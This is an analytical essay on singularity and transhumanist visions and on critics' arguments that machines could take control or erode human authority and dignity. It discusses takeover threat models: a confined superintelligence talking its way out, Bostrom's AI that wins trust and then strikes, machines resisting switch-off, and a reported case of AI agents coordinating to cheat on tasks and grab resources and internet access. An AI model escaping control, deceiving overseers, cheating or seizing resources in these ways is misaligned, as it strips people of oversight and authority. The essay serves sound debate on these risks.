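# Critics and defenders of the singularity and transhumanism on the future standing of human beings

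## What the singularity and transhumanist visions promise human beings

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. A technological singularity is a predicted point after which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. The two ideas developed separately, and a person can hold one without the other, but both lead people to expect minds far superior to any present human mind, perhaps within decades. Many transhumanists welcome the prospect. Their critics reply that human beings would lose their standing, and some argue that this would happen even if the machines were friendly and the treatments worked. Enthusiasts have promised several different things, and whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which promise is in question.

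### Transhumanism and the posthuman

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement, and the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall used it in 1940. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed it in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* (reprinted in a journal in 2015) as the name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, and need not leave this to a few exceptional people. He summarized the idea as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley compared man to someone who suddenly finds himself managing director of evolution, a job he never asked for and cannot refuse. He had in mind mostly education, better towns, and techniques for developing talent and the inner life, and his proposal did not involve computers or implants.

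The modern movement dropped the first half of that formula. It took shape around 1990 among the Extropians, a group around the philosopher Max More named after "extropy", their metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the movement coined the word "transhumanism" independently and learned of Huxley's use only years later. In 1990 he defined it as philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. He writes that human nature is one point on an evolutionary path and that we owe it no allegiance. Transhumanists want to improve people by changing their biology as well as through the education and culture that humanists had relied on.

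More makes this promise to individuals. His principles include self-direction and an open society, and he opposes authoritarian control, so a transhumanist future as he describes it would give each person more power over their own body and mind than anyone has now. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds an early form of the idea in Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), in which God tells man that he has no fixed form and must shape himself. This history makes it harder for critics of transhumanism to claim the word "dignity" for their own side.

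*The Transhumanist FAQ*, which transhumanists wrote to set out their common ground, defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that it is no longer clearly human by present standards. Max More adds freedom from disease, ageing and inevitable death, a free choice of bodily form, far better thinking, and emotions that each person can adjust, for example to feel more joy and less anger. Under the FAQ's definition, a posthuman could be a person who has changed a great deal or a machine that people built, and the difference matters greatly for the standing of human beings.

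Most transhumanists are functionalists about the mind, so they think a person could survive the change. On this view, a mental state such as a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role between sensations, other mental states and behaviour. Any physical system that plays this role will do, even if it isn't made of neurons. More thinks the same mind and personality might persist while synthetic parts gradually took over the work of a brain's neurons. Uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind from brain to computer, rests on the same reasoning. If functionalism is false, the upload may only resemble a person who has died.

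### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for a singularity takes up a few sentences in a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Step by step it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
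3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile.

Once one grants the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine would be a better designer than any human engineer. Whether its redesigns would lead to runaway improvement depends on how much each one adds. Suppose the first redesign raises ability by an amount *g*, and each later redesign brings *r* times the gain of the one before. The total gain is then *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is less than 1, the total never passes *g*/(1 − *r*); with *r* = ½, for example, it approaches 2*g*. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until it reaches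 physical limits. Good's argument does not establish which case holds, and sceptics who expect diminishing returns are in effect assuming that *r* is small. Even a finite total could leave people far behind, though, if *g* is large or *r* is close to 1.

The last step depends on a condition, which the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) quotes in full in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom quotes the same passage but stops just before this clause, and without it Good seems to promise that people will never need to invent anything again. The full sentence makes that promise only if the machine is docile. Good also relies on the machine, rather than on people, to work out how it can be controlled, so human control would depend from the first day on the machine's cooperation.

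In an earlier report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper nonetheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

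### Vinge, Kurzweil and the singularitarians

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did the most to popularize the term "singularity", in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, which he described as the point at which all our existing models of the world stop working.

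Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could fairly call the user superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

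Vinge expected a break rather than just faster progress because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speed would differ from us roughly as we differ from other animals. Vinge added that speed was the less important difference. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like.

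This is why Vinge rejected Good's idea of a docile machine. An ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He thought confinement would fail because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that also let it escape. Building strict rules into its mind would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour those rivals. He thought the same competition made the singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, since if one country banned advances in automation, someone else would make them first. His argument relies heavily on the comparison with rabbits, but humans and rabbits did not design each other, whereas people would choose at least the first machine's aims. Vinge granted something like this when he wrote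 that we are the initiators and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on this development. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles about every two years, which means it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. According to Müller, Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would match the computing capacity of the human brain by 2010, that uploading would be possible by 2030, and that the singularity would come in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil also predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he repeated the dates 2029 and 2045 in a sequel in 2024. Müller objects that processing power is not the same as intelligence, which is surely right, though he grants that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. The record of such predictions is mixed so far.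 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did, and Vinge's window has four years left.

Kurzweil and Vinge use the word "singularity" somewhat differently. Kurzweil extrapolates a smooth curve past the singularity, whereas Vinge held that nobody can extrapolate anything beyond that point. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) looked for what the careful versions of the idea have in common and found three elements: acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. These elements help in assessing looser uses of the word. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as a single exponential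 curve with no decisive tipping point. His description includes acceleration but not obviously a discontinuity, although Eden allows that a discontinuity could be spread over decades. Transhumanists disagree about whether to expect a discontinuity, and Bostrom noted in 2005 that some of them thought any sudden change from AI improbable.

The meaning of "singularitarian" has also shifted. When the Extropian Mark Plus coined the word in 1991, it meant someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. It later came to mean an activist who thinks the singularity is desirable if people guide it well, and who works to bring it about safely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the activist view in *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, and co-founded an institute to pursue it the same year. Within eight months he began to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence, and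 he turned from hastening superintelligence to the problem of making it friendly. Kurzweil uses a milder definition, in which a singularitarian is anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. The shift from believer to activist matters morally because activists, unlike people who only make a prediction that may be true or false, owe others an account of what their aim would do to them.

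### Served, merged or replaced

In the promised futures, machines may serve humans, humans may merge with machines, or machines may replace humans. Vinge's essay includes all three possibilities.

Good hoped that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, that nobody would need to work any longer, and that people would remain in charge. Vinge found the idea attractive. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought this arrangement was unlikely to last, and he remarked that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being. Even in his most extravagant hopes, people who stayed as they are would get only kind treatment and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", without actually being in control.

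Merger is the proposal that people join with machines, by implants or by uploading, and so share in superintelligence. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. Vinge called the general approach "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His suggestions ranged from letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to wiring computers to nerves and brains. His great hope was that humans would become their own successors, remember their roots, and so temper any injustice to those who remained behind. But he worried that a mind living for thousands of years must grow or else repeat itself like a tape loop, and that once it had grown enough, it might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it used to be. He also saw that if pieces of a self can be copied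 and joined to other selves, it is hard to say who has been promised what. Nor did he think amplification was clearly safer than AI.

Replacement can mean extinction, which Vinge considered possible. He thought it might be more frightening if superhuman minds kept minds of about human ability for use as components in devices or in the lower functions of larger minds, with some doing nothing but processing signals. None of these minds would have to be biological, yet they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human. The roboticist Hans Moravec, however, welcomed replacement and regarded the machines as humanity's "mind children".

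Eden complains that "singularity" refers both to a machine takeover, which writers usually describe as a catastrophe, and to the rise of superintelligent posthumans, which they usually describe as a triumph, and that the two get confused. The confusion comes partly from the subject itself, because one outcome can turn into another. An uploaded mind might change until it has nothing in common with the person who was uploaded, in which case merging with a machine would have gradually replaced that person. Machines meant to serve people might come to make every decision while people only appear to decide, an arrangement that is no longer service and that Good had no name for.

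### Four senses of human status

Critics who say that these futures would lower the status of human beings may mean any of four different losses.

Authority is the power of human beings to decide what happens to them and their world. Rank is their place relative to other minds in ability, usefulness or prestige. Moral status is how much a being's interests and rights count, apart from its usefulness to others. Dignity is the worth a person has without having to earn it, and the respect that others owe to that worth.

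People often lose one of these and keep another. A retired judge with dementia loses authority over her house and money when a court appoints a guardian for her. But she keeps her dignity, and it is still wrong for a nurse to mock her.

The three futures threaten different items on this list. If machines serve us, humans have already lost their rank in intellect, and the dispute is over whether they can still keep their authority. Good thought they could if the machines were docile; Vinge thought they could not. In a merger, the people who join, or their successors, keep a high rank, while those who decline fall behind their former equals. That raises questions of dignity and moral status that do not arise when the only superior minds are machines in our service. Replacement ends both human authority and human rank, and the remaining dispute is over whether the newcomers' existence could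 make up for the loss.

Moral status is the hardest to predict, because it depends on what the superior minds would be willing to recognise. Vinge remembered a rule of Good's from the 1960s, though he could not trace the source, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. The rule is appealing, but Vinge noted that the superior party has no obvious payoff from following it and that most of his friends did not believe in it.

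### How far machines are already ahead

Of the four, rank in ability is the one in which machines are already partly superior. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in *Claude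 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

Language models have shown less skill at controlling a body than at mathematics, where one could outpace a professional mathematician towards the end of a hard proof. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. Even in simulation, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 test episodes.

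This unevenness supports Müller's objection that Kurzweil and Bostrom treat intelligence as a single scale on which every mind has a place. A single scale would imply one moment when machines overtake people, but with many scales people can lose first place in one activity after another, over years, while still holding it in others. People also don't lose authority simply because they lose first place. Alpöge says he guided the approach to the proof until near the end.

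## The argument that superior machines would take command

Ministers give orders to scientists far cleverer than themselves, so critics who fear machine rule need more than a forecast of superior machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines will come to exceed human beings in intellect, and in the physical power at their disposal.
2. When one party is much abler than another, it ends up controlling the resources and decisions that matter to both.
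3. Nothing reliably binds the abler machines to human wishes.
4. So human beings lose their authority.

Good's condition that the machine be docile amounts to denying premise 3, as does the later hope of building a "Friendly AI". Premise 2 is harder to assess because control can change hands in two ways. Machines with aims of their own might seize it from people who resist, or people might give it away through many small decisions that each make sense at the time, until they can no longer take it back. This gradual handover requires no hostile machine and very little physical power, so an objection that rules out seizure may not rule it out.

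### From Butler to de Garis

The English writer Samuel Butler made the argument as early as 1863, in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He treated machines as a new kind of life that humans were breeding and that was evolving much faster than animals or plants ever had. In time, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would depend on us as we depend on our livestock, but he called for the destruction of every machine. He was a satirist, so it is hard to know how much of this he meant. His reason for expecting kindness does not apply to the most recent versions of the argument, which begin with machines that no longer depend on us.

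Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a takeover is all but inevitable once machines are more intelligent than people. He expected businesses to keep automating because it is profitable, and rival armies to keep giving their weapons more independence. Among machines that can modify themselves, he argued, those that happen to develop a will to survive will be the hardest to switch off, so machines could come to resist us even if nobody designed them to. But engineers also select among machines, and they generally prefer the ones they can turn off, so Warwick needs a further reason to think that the resistant ones would prevail. John Durant, who reviewed the book in the *New Statesman*, complained that Warwick credited machines with human motives. Warwick had written, for instance, that the chess computer Deep Blue let Garry Kasparov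 win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game who was the better player.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known version of the argument. He had written software on which much of the early internet ran, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar and to a passage he then found in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Readers learned only on turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski had written the passage. Kaczynski was the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought him criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt that he had to confront it.

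Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and he considers two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions, and people drift into dependence on them. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines, and nobody needs other people's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might reduce the birth rate until most of humanity died out. A soft-hearted one would make sure everyone had good health, a wholesome hobby and "treatment" for any discontent, and people might be happy, but they would have the status of "domestic animals". Premise 3 is false in this second case, because the machines obey orders, but nearly everybody still loses authority.

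Joy found support for Kaczynski in Moravec's argument from ecology. Moravec wrote that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. When the isthmus of Panama joined the two Americas, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, although their metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems were only slightly more effective. Moravec argued that robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until people could no longer afford to live.

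Moravec's marsupial analogy is probably the best support for premise 2 in the older literature, because it doesn't require the robots to want power. He thought governments could delay the outcome by taxing the robot industries and supporting people in high style, perhaps for a long while, and that our main job in this century would be to secure the robots' cooperation by passing laws requiring them to be "nice". The marsupials had no government, so the analogy describes what would happen if people had already lost control of the state, and whether they would lose it is the point in dispute.

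Joy worried more about destruction than about machine rule. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can all copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited harm. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to verify for technologies with large commercial markets.

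The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected people to fight over such a proposal. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict late in this century between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would rather fight than accept the risk. He thought it could kill billions, given the weapons of that period. In his forecast, the killing starts before any machine has seized power, because both sides already believe premises 1 and 2.

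### How people could lose control without a takeover

In Kaczynski's drift case, machines gain control without rebelling. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until the decisions that keep it running are too difficult for human beings to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy. More recently, Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, told readers of *Time* that key decisions across global society could soon pass to machines.

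Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, supplied the mechanism that Kaczynski had only sketched. They observe that economies, cultures and states give people a fair amount of what they want. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, since people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more to the fact that none of these systems has ever been able to run without human labour and thought. Because we have never seen this dependence disappear, it is hard to tell how much we owe to it. If AI removes it, the systems may stop serving people even though each AI does exactly what its owner asked.

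Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make things that people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind its rivals. Workers then lose their income, and firms produce for whoever receives it instead. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so people might feel prosperous until quite late.

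States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who need an educated workforce build schools, and rulers who need a willing army tend to extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines for policing would be in a similar position, and it could also detect and stop a protest before it grew.

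Their less familiar argument is about culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its holders tended to die out with them. Machines that write, select and pass on ideas, increasingly to other machines, would remove that limit, and more harmful ideas could keep spreading.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another only moves the problem. If the state taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, for example, people who had lost their hold on the economy would depend on the goodwill of the state, which would have gained economic leverage over them just as it needed them less. They distinguish two end points. In "relative disempowerment" people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In "absolute disempowerment" they struggle to obtain land, energy or even food, although the economy is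 booming by the usual measures. The paper compares people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm. This is close to Butler's picture, though farmers need their cattle and these systems may not need people.

One might suppose that the owners of the machines, at least, would do well. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubts it. He imagines firms whose AI works exactly as intended, in a market that governments leave alone, and writes the earnings that all firms together retain as

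RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, w wages, L labour, K capital, i the dividends and interest that households receive on that capital, δ depreciation and g net taxes. Firms that retain more grow faster, so competition favours higher retained earnings (RE). This pushes wages down. It also pushes i towards zero, because a firm that pays nothing to human owners can reinvest everything and outgrow a firm that pays dividends. Firms also do not need wealthy people to allocate capital, since by Pueyo's figures automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of share trading in the United States. He is less certain that human labour would disappear. Some people might keep badly paid jobs because machines consume scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements.

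Pueyo's thought experiment deliberately leaves out politics. In the real world, shareholders can vote out a board that stops paying them, and firms without owners could spread only through a change in the law or a great deal of inattention. Still, the thought experiment gives Kaczynski's elite a reason to worry about its own position.

The strength of the drift argument depends mostly on whether people can keep deliberate control of institutions that no longer depend on them. The evidence is thinner than the detail of the argument suggests. Rentier states offer some support, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, presumably because its institutions were sound before the oil arrived. Pensioners in most rich countries do no paid work yet have a great deal of political influence. But pensioners vote in societies that still need their children's work, and Norway's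 government still needs Norwegians to staff it. Nobody has observed a state that could do without nearly all of its people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore identify a real support for human authority, but their argument does not establish how much authority would remain without it.

### The kindly ruler

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) argues that even if the machines in charge were good and stayed good, the result would be much closer to a dystopia than to the promised utopia. When she had recently moved to San Francisco, someone building AI at one of the large companies told her that he expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one far better than everyone dying. Teslo found that such thinking was common, and that many people regarded rule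 by a kind machine as one of the better possibilities. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand over control to an all-powerful AI, which would then have the final say over the future of our species. He cites Teslo's estimate, which is one observer's impression, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied that he or his company favours a handover, but Williams does not believe him.

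Supporters argue that machine control could be desirable, not just inevitable. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing control to AIs that think hard about ethics and act on their conclusions, partly because the alternative might lock in the moral beliefs of people living now. That risk is serious if our descendants would regard some of our practices as we regard slavery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but finds every alternative at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

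Premise 3 is ambiguous, as the example of the kindly ruler shows. A machine bound to human wishes could be one that does what is good for us or one that does what we tell it. A benevolent ruler does what is good for us without obeying us, and we keep our authority only if the machine obeys. Under such a ruler, humanity would be like the retired judge under guardianship, except that her guardian answers to a court. No human court could overrule a superintelligence, or perhaps even follow its reasons. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has raised this difficulty about benevolent power in general.

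Defenders of a handover can fairly reply that most people already decide very little about how the world is run. One vote hardly ever settles an election, and people leave medicines, bridges and interest rates to experts. But voters can dismiss a government and patients can change doctors, so they keep an authority that a permanent handover would take away. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports Teslo's further objection that such a handover would bind later generations who had no part in the choice. A right of withdrawal might not help much if Kaczynski was right that a dependent society could not survive withdrawing. Some critics object to the machines' kindness itself. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recoils from a future in which "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential while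 people enjoy the benefits.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long attacked premise 2. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he accuses people who fear machine rule of confusing intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and a being could be very intelligent without wanting power over anyone. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection shaped both, but engineers need not combine them in a machine. This is a good answer to Warwick where he treats Deep Blue as a gloating rival, and to any version of the argument that infers ambition from ability alone.

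That answer is weaker against Bostrom, who argues that a machine could take control because control is useful for almost any aim. *Toward Dystopia*, Gladden Pappin's First Things review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen. A weak AI wins people's confidence, and once it has a decisive advantage it "strikes" and becomes the only decision-making power in the world. Its final goal might be as agreeable as making people smile, which it could achieve by manipulating their facial nerves. Pappin himself suggests that the human failings Bostrom complains about, such as our aversion to risk, might save us from building such a machine.

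There is now some direct evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes incidents in the summer of 2026 in which groups of AI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Nobody had to give those agents a desire for power, which poses a difficulty for Pinker's argument, although acquiring resources to finish a task is far from ruling a country. In a public letter, Pinker gave his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) replied that his public writing on the subject had been dishonourable.

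Pinker's objection is relevant to the claim that machines would seize control, but not to the claim that control would gradually pass to them. In Moravec's market and in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, this happens because firms, officials and customers want cheaper and better services, so it could happen even if the machines had no desires.

### Whether giving up the research would be worse

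Kurzweil disputed Joy's remedy but none of his premises. In *The Singularity Is Near* he asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling the development of bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same technology. He also argued that a broad ban would need something like a totalitarian government to enforce it and would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would continue it. He did accept restrictions on particular dangerous applications. In 2010 the legal scholar John McGinnis added that governments could hardly verify a ban on advanced AI, since it has so many peaceful uses and is easy to hide. He recommended speeding up the development of friendly AI instead.

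Alexander makes a similar case today. He wants to give scientists the time and resources to solve the alignment problem, and he thinks a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

Kurzweil's appeal to cancer patients is powerful but insufficient, because Joy wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies, and a society could fund new cancer treatments while refusing to build a machine that outthinks it. Kurzweil's point about enforcement is stronger, but it gives more reason to worry about drift. If nobody can risk holding back because a competitor will go ahead, the pressure that defeats a ban will also defeat a firm or ministry that tries to keep human beings in charge of its decisions.

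### Whether society would let it happen

The most direct attack on premise 3 came within weeks of Joy's article. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of "tunnel vision" because he saw the technology advancing rapidly but overlooked the people who might steer it. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher, recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours then drastically slowed the growth of nuclear power. Genetic engineering had looked just as unstoppable a year before their response, until consumer boycotts and protests forced companies such as Monsanto to retreat. Brown and Duguid think even wrong prophecies can be useful, since Malthus and H. G. Wells helped prevent the disasters they predicted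 by alarming people into action.

Part of Brown and Duguid's reply is out of date. They reassured readers that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Machines have since passed that mark easily. Their argument about society does not depend on those claims, and it remains a strong objection to any story in which technology overwhelms a passive public. But in each of their examples people could withhold something, such as their custom, their votes or their consent to a reactor next door. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to weaken those sources of influence. Brown and Duguid's objection is therefore most convincing early in a drift toward machine control, while companies and governments still need the people who object.

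Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies the social objection to the argument about drift. He complains that all the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* reinforce the danger, as if people would watch their own displacement without reacting. He doubts they would, because people have resisted before: English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He expects "AI-loyalists" who live off the industry to form one bloc and people who have lost work or autonomy to form an opposing one. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

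Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt mainly to say that an AI-equipped state could forestall it, which could happen only once such a state exists. But Jedlička's examples are less comforting about how the struggle would end. By his own account, the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Differences between countries may not protect anyone either, if governments that keep humans in charge fear losing ground to governments that don't.

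Torres, a philosopher and a persistent critic of transhumanism, likewise complains that people who hope for a handover describe the world after the machines have taken charge but hardly consider how the transition would unfold. Torres maintains that very nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want superintelligence to run it, and doubts that most of them would change their minds once they heard what the posthuman paradise had to offer. If that is so, an attempted handover could well end in war, which is roughly what de Garis predicted. Torres offers this as a hypothesis and advocates nothing beyond debate and persuasion.

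This undermines the peaceful version of premise 2, in which people step aside because the machines are better at governing. It does not show that people would keep their authority, because they might lose the war. It also applies mainly to an announced handover. People can reject a proposal to let an AI govern them and still accept its advice as patients, managers and voters, one decision after another, because the advice is good.

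## The argument that equal human dignity would be lost

Bioconservatives oppose radical enhancement because they think it endangers human nature or dignity. The loss they fear could happen even in a peaceful country where every treatment worked, everyone had chosen freely and no machine had taken command. Most of them wrote in the early 2000s with genes and drugs in mind, so it is not obvious what their arguments imply about a superior machine.

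### Fukuyama's shared essence

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is known for arguing that liberal democracy may be the final form of government. He later decided that science was the real weakness of this thesis, because a political system that suits human nature may not suit an altered one. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that the gravest threat from biotechnology is that it will change human nature and so move us into a "posthuman" stage of history. His model for this threat is *Brave New World*, the 1932 novel by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, in which the state breeds people in castes and keeps them content with a drug.

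According to Walker, in *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama considers God, human law and custom, and nature as possible sources of rights. He passes over God because people rarely reach political agreement on religious questions, and he rejects law and custom because they differ from place to place and so cannot support universal rights, which leaves human nature. But people differ in talent, strength and intelligence, so if they are equal in dignity, they must share something beneath these differences. Fukuyama calls it "Factor X". It is reason, language, moral choice, consciousness and emotion combined in a human whole, rather than any one of them alone, and every member of the species has a genetic endowment that allows them to become such a whole.

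When *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama (2004) chose transhumanism. He wrote that advanced societies have slowly and painfully drawn a "red line" around the human being and given everyone inside it legal and political equality. In his account, the most serious political fights in American history were over who belonged inside the line, which in 1776 excluded women and black people. Transhumanists want to modify the human essence that the line encloses, so Fukuyama asks what rights enhanced people would claim over those they left behind, and whether the others would have any real choice but to follow. In his book *Our Posthuman Future*, he recalls a late letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama says biotechnology could let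 us breed both kinds of people.

He also takes from Nietzsche the idea that if there are gradations between human and nonhuman, there are gradations among humans too, so even people who had refused enhancement would start to rank one another. He fears that all this could happen unnoticed, and The Nation's *The Body Shop* quotes him as saying that we might "not even see that the watershed had been breached".

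In a 2025 interview, Walker's *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama still held that rights are embedded in human nature. He thought it unlikely that anyone would breed a race of slaves, and more likely that elites would separate themselves genetically from everyone else. He said that medieval aristocrats were taller than the poor because they ate better, and that this visible difference reinforced the belief in political rank. When Walker asked whether Neanderthals would have had rights, Fukuyama answered that we would want to protect beings who feel pain and love their children, but that a race whose minds never developed past the age of seven should perhaps not have certain human rights, such as the vote. He added that people with severe Alzheimer's disease already lack some rights that other adults have.

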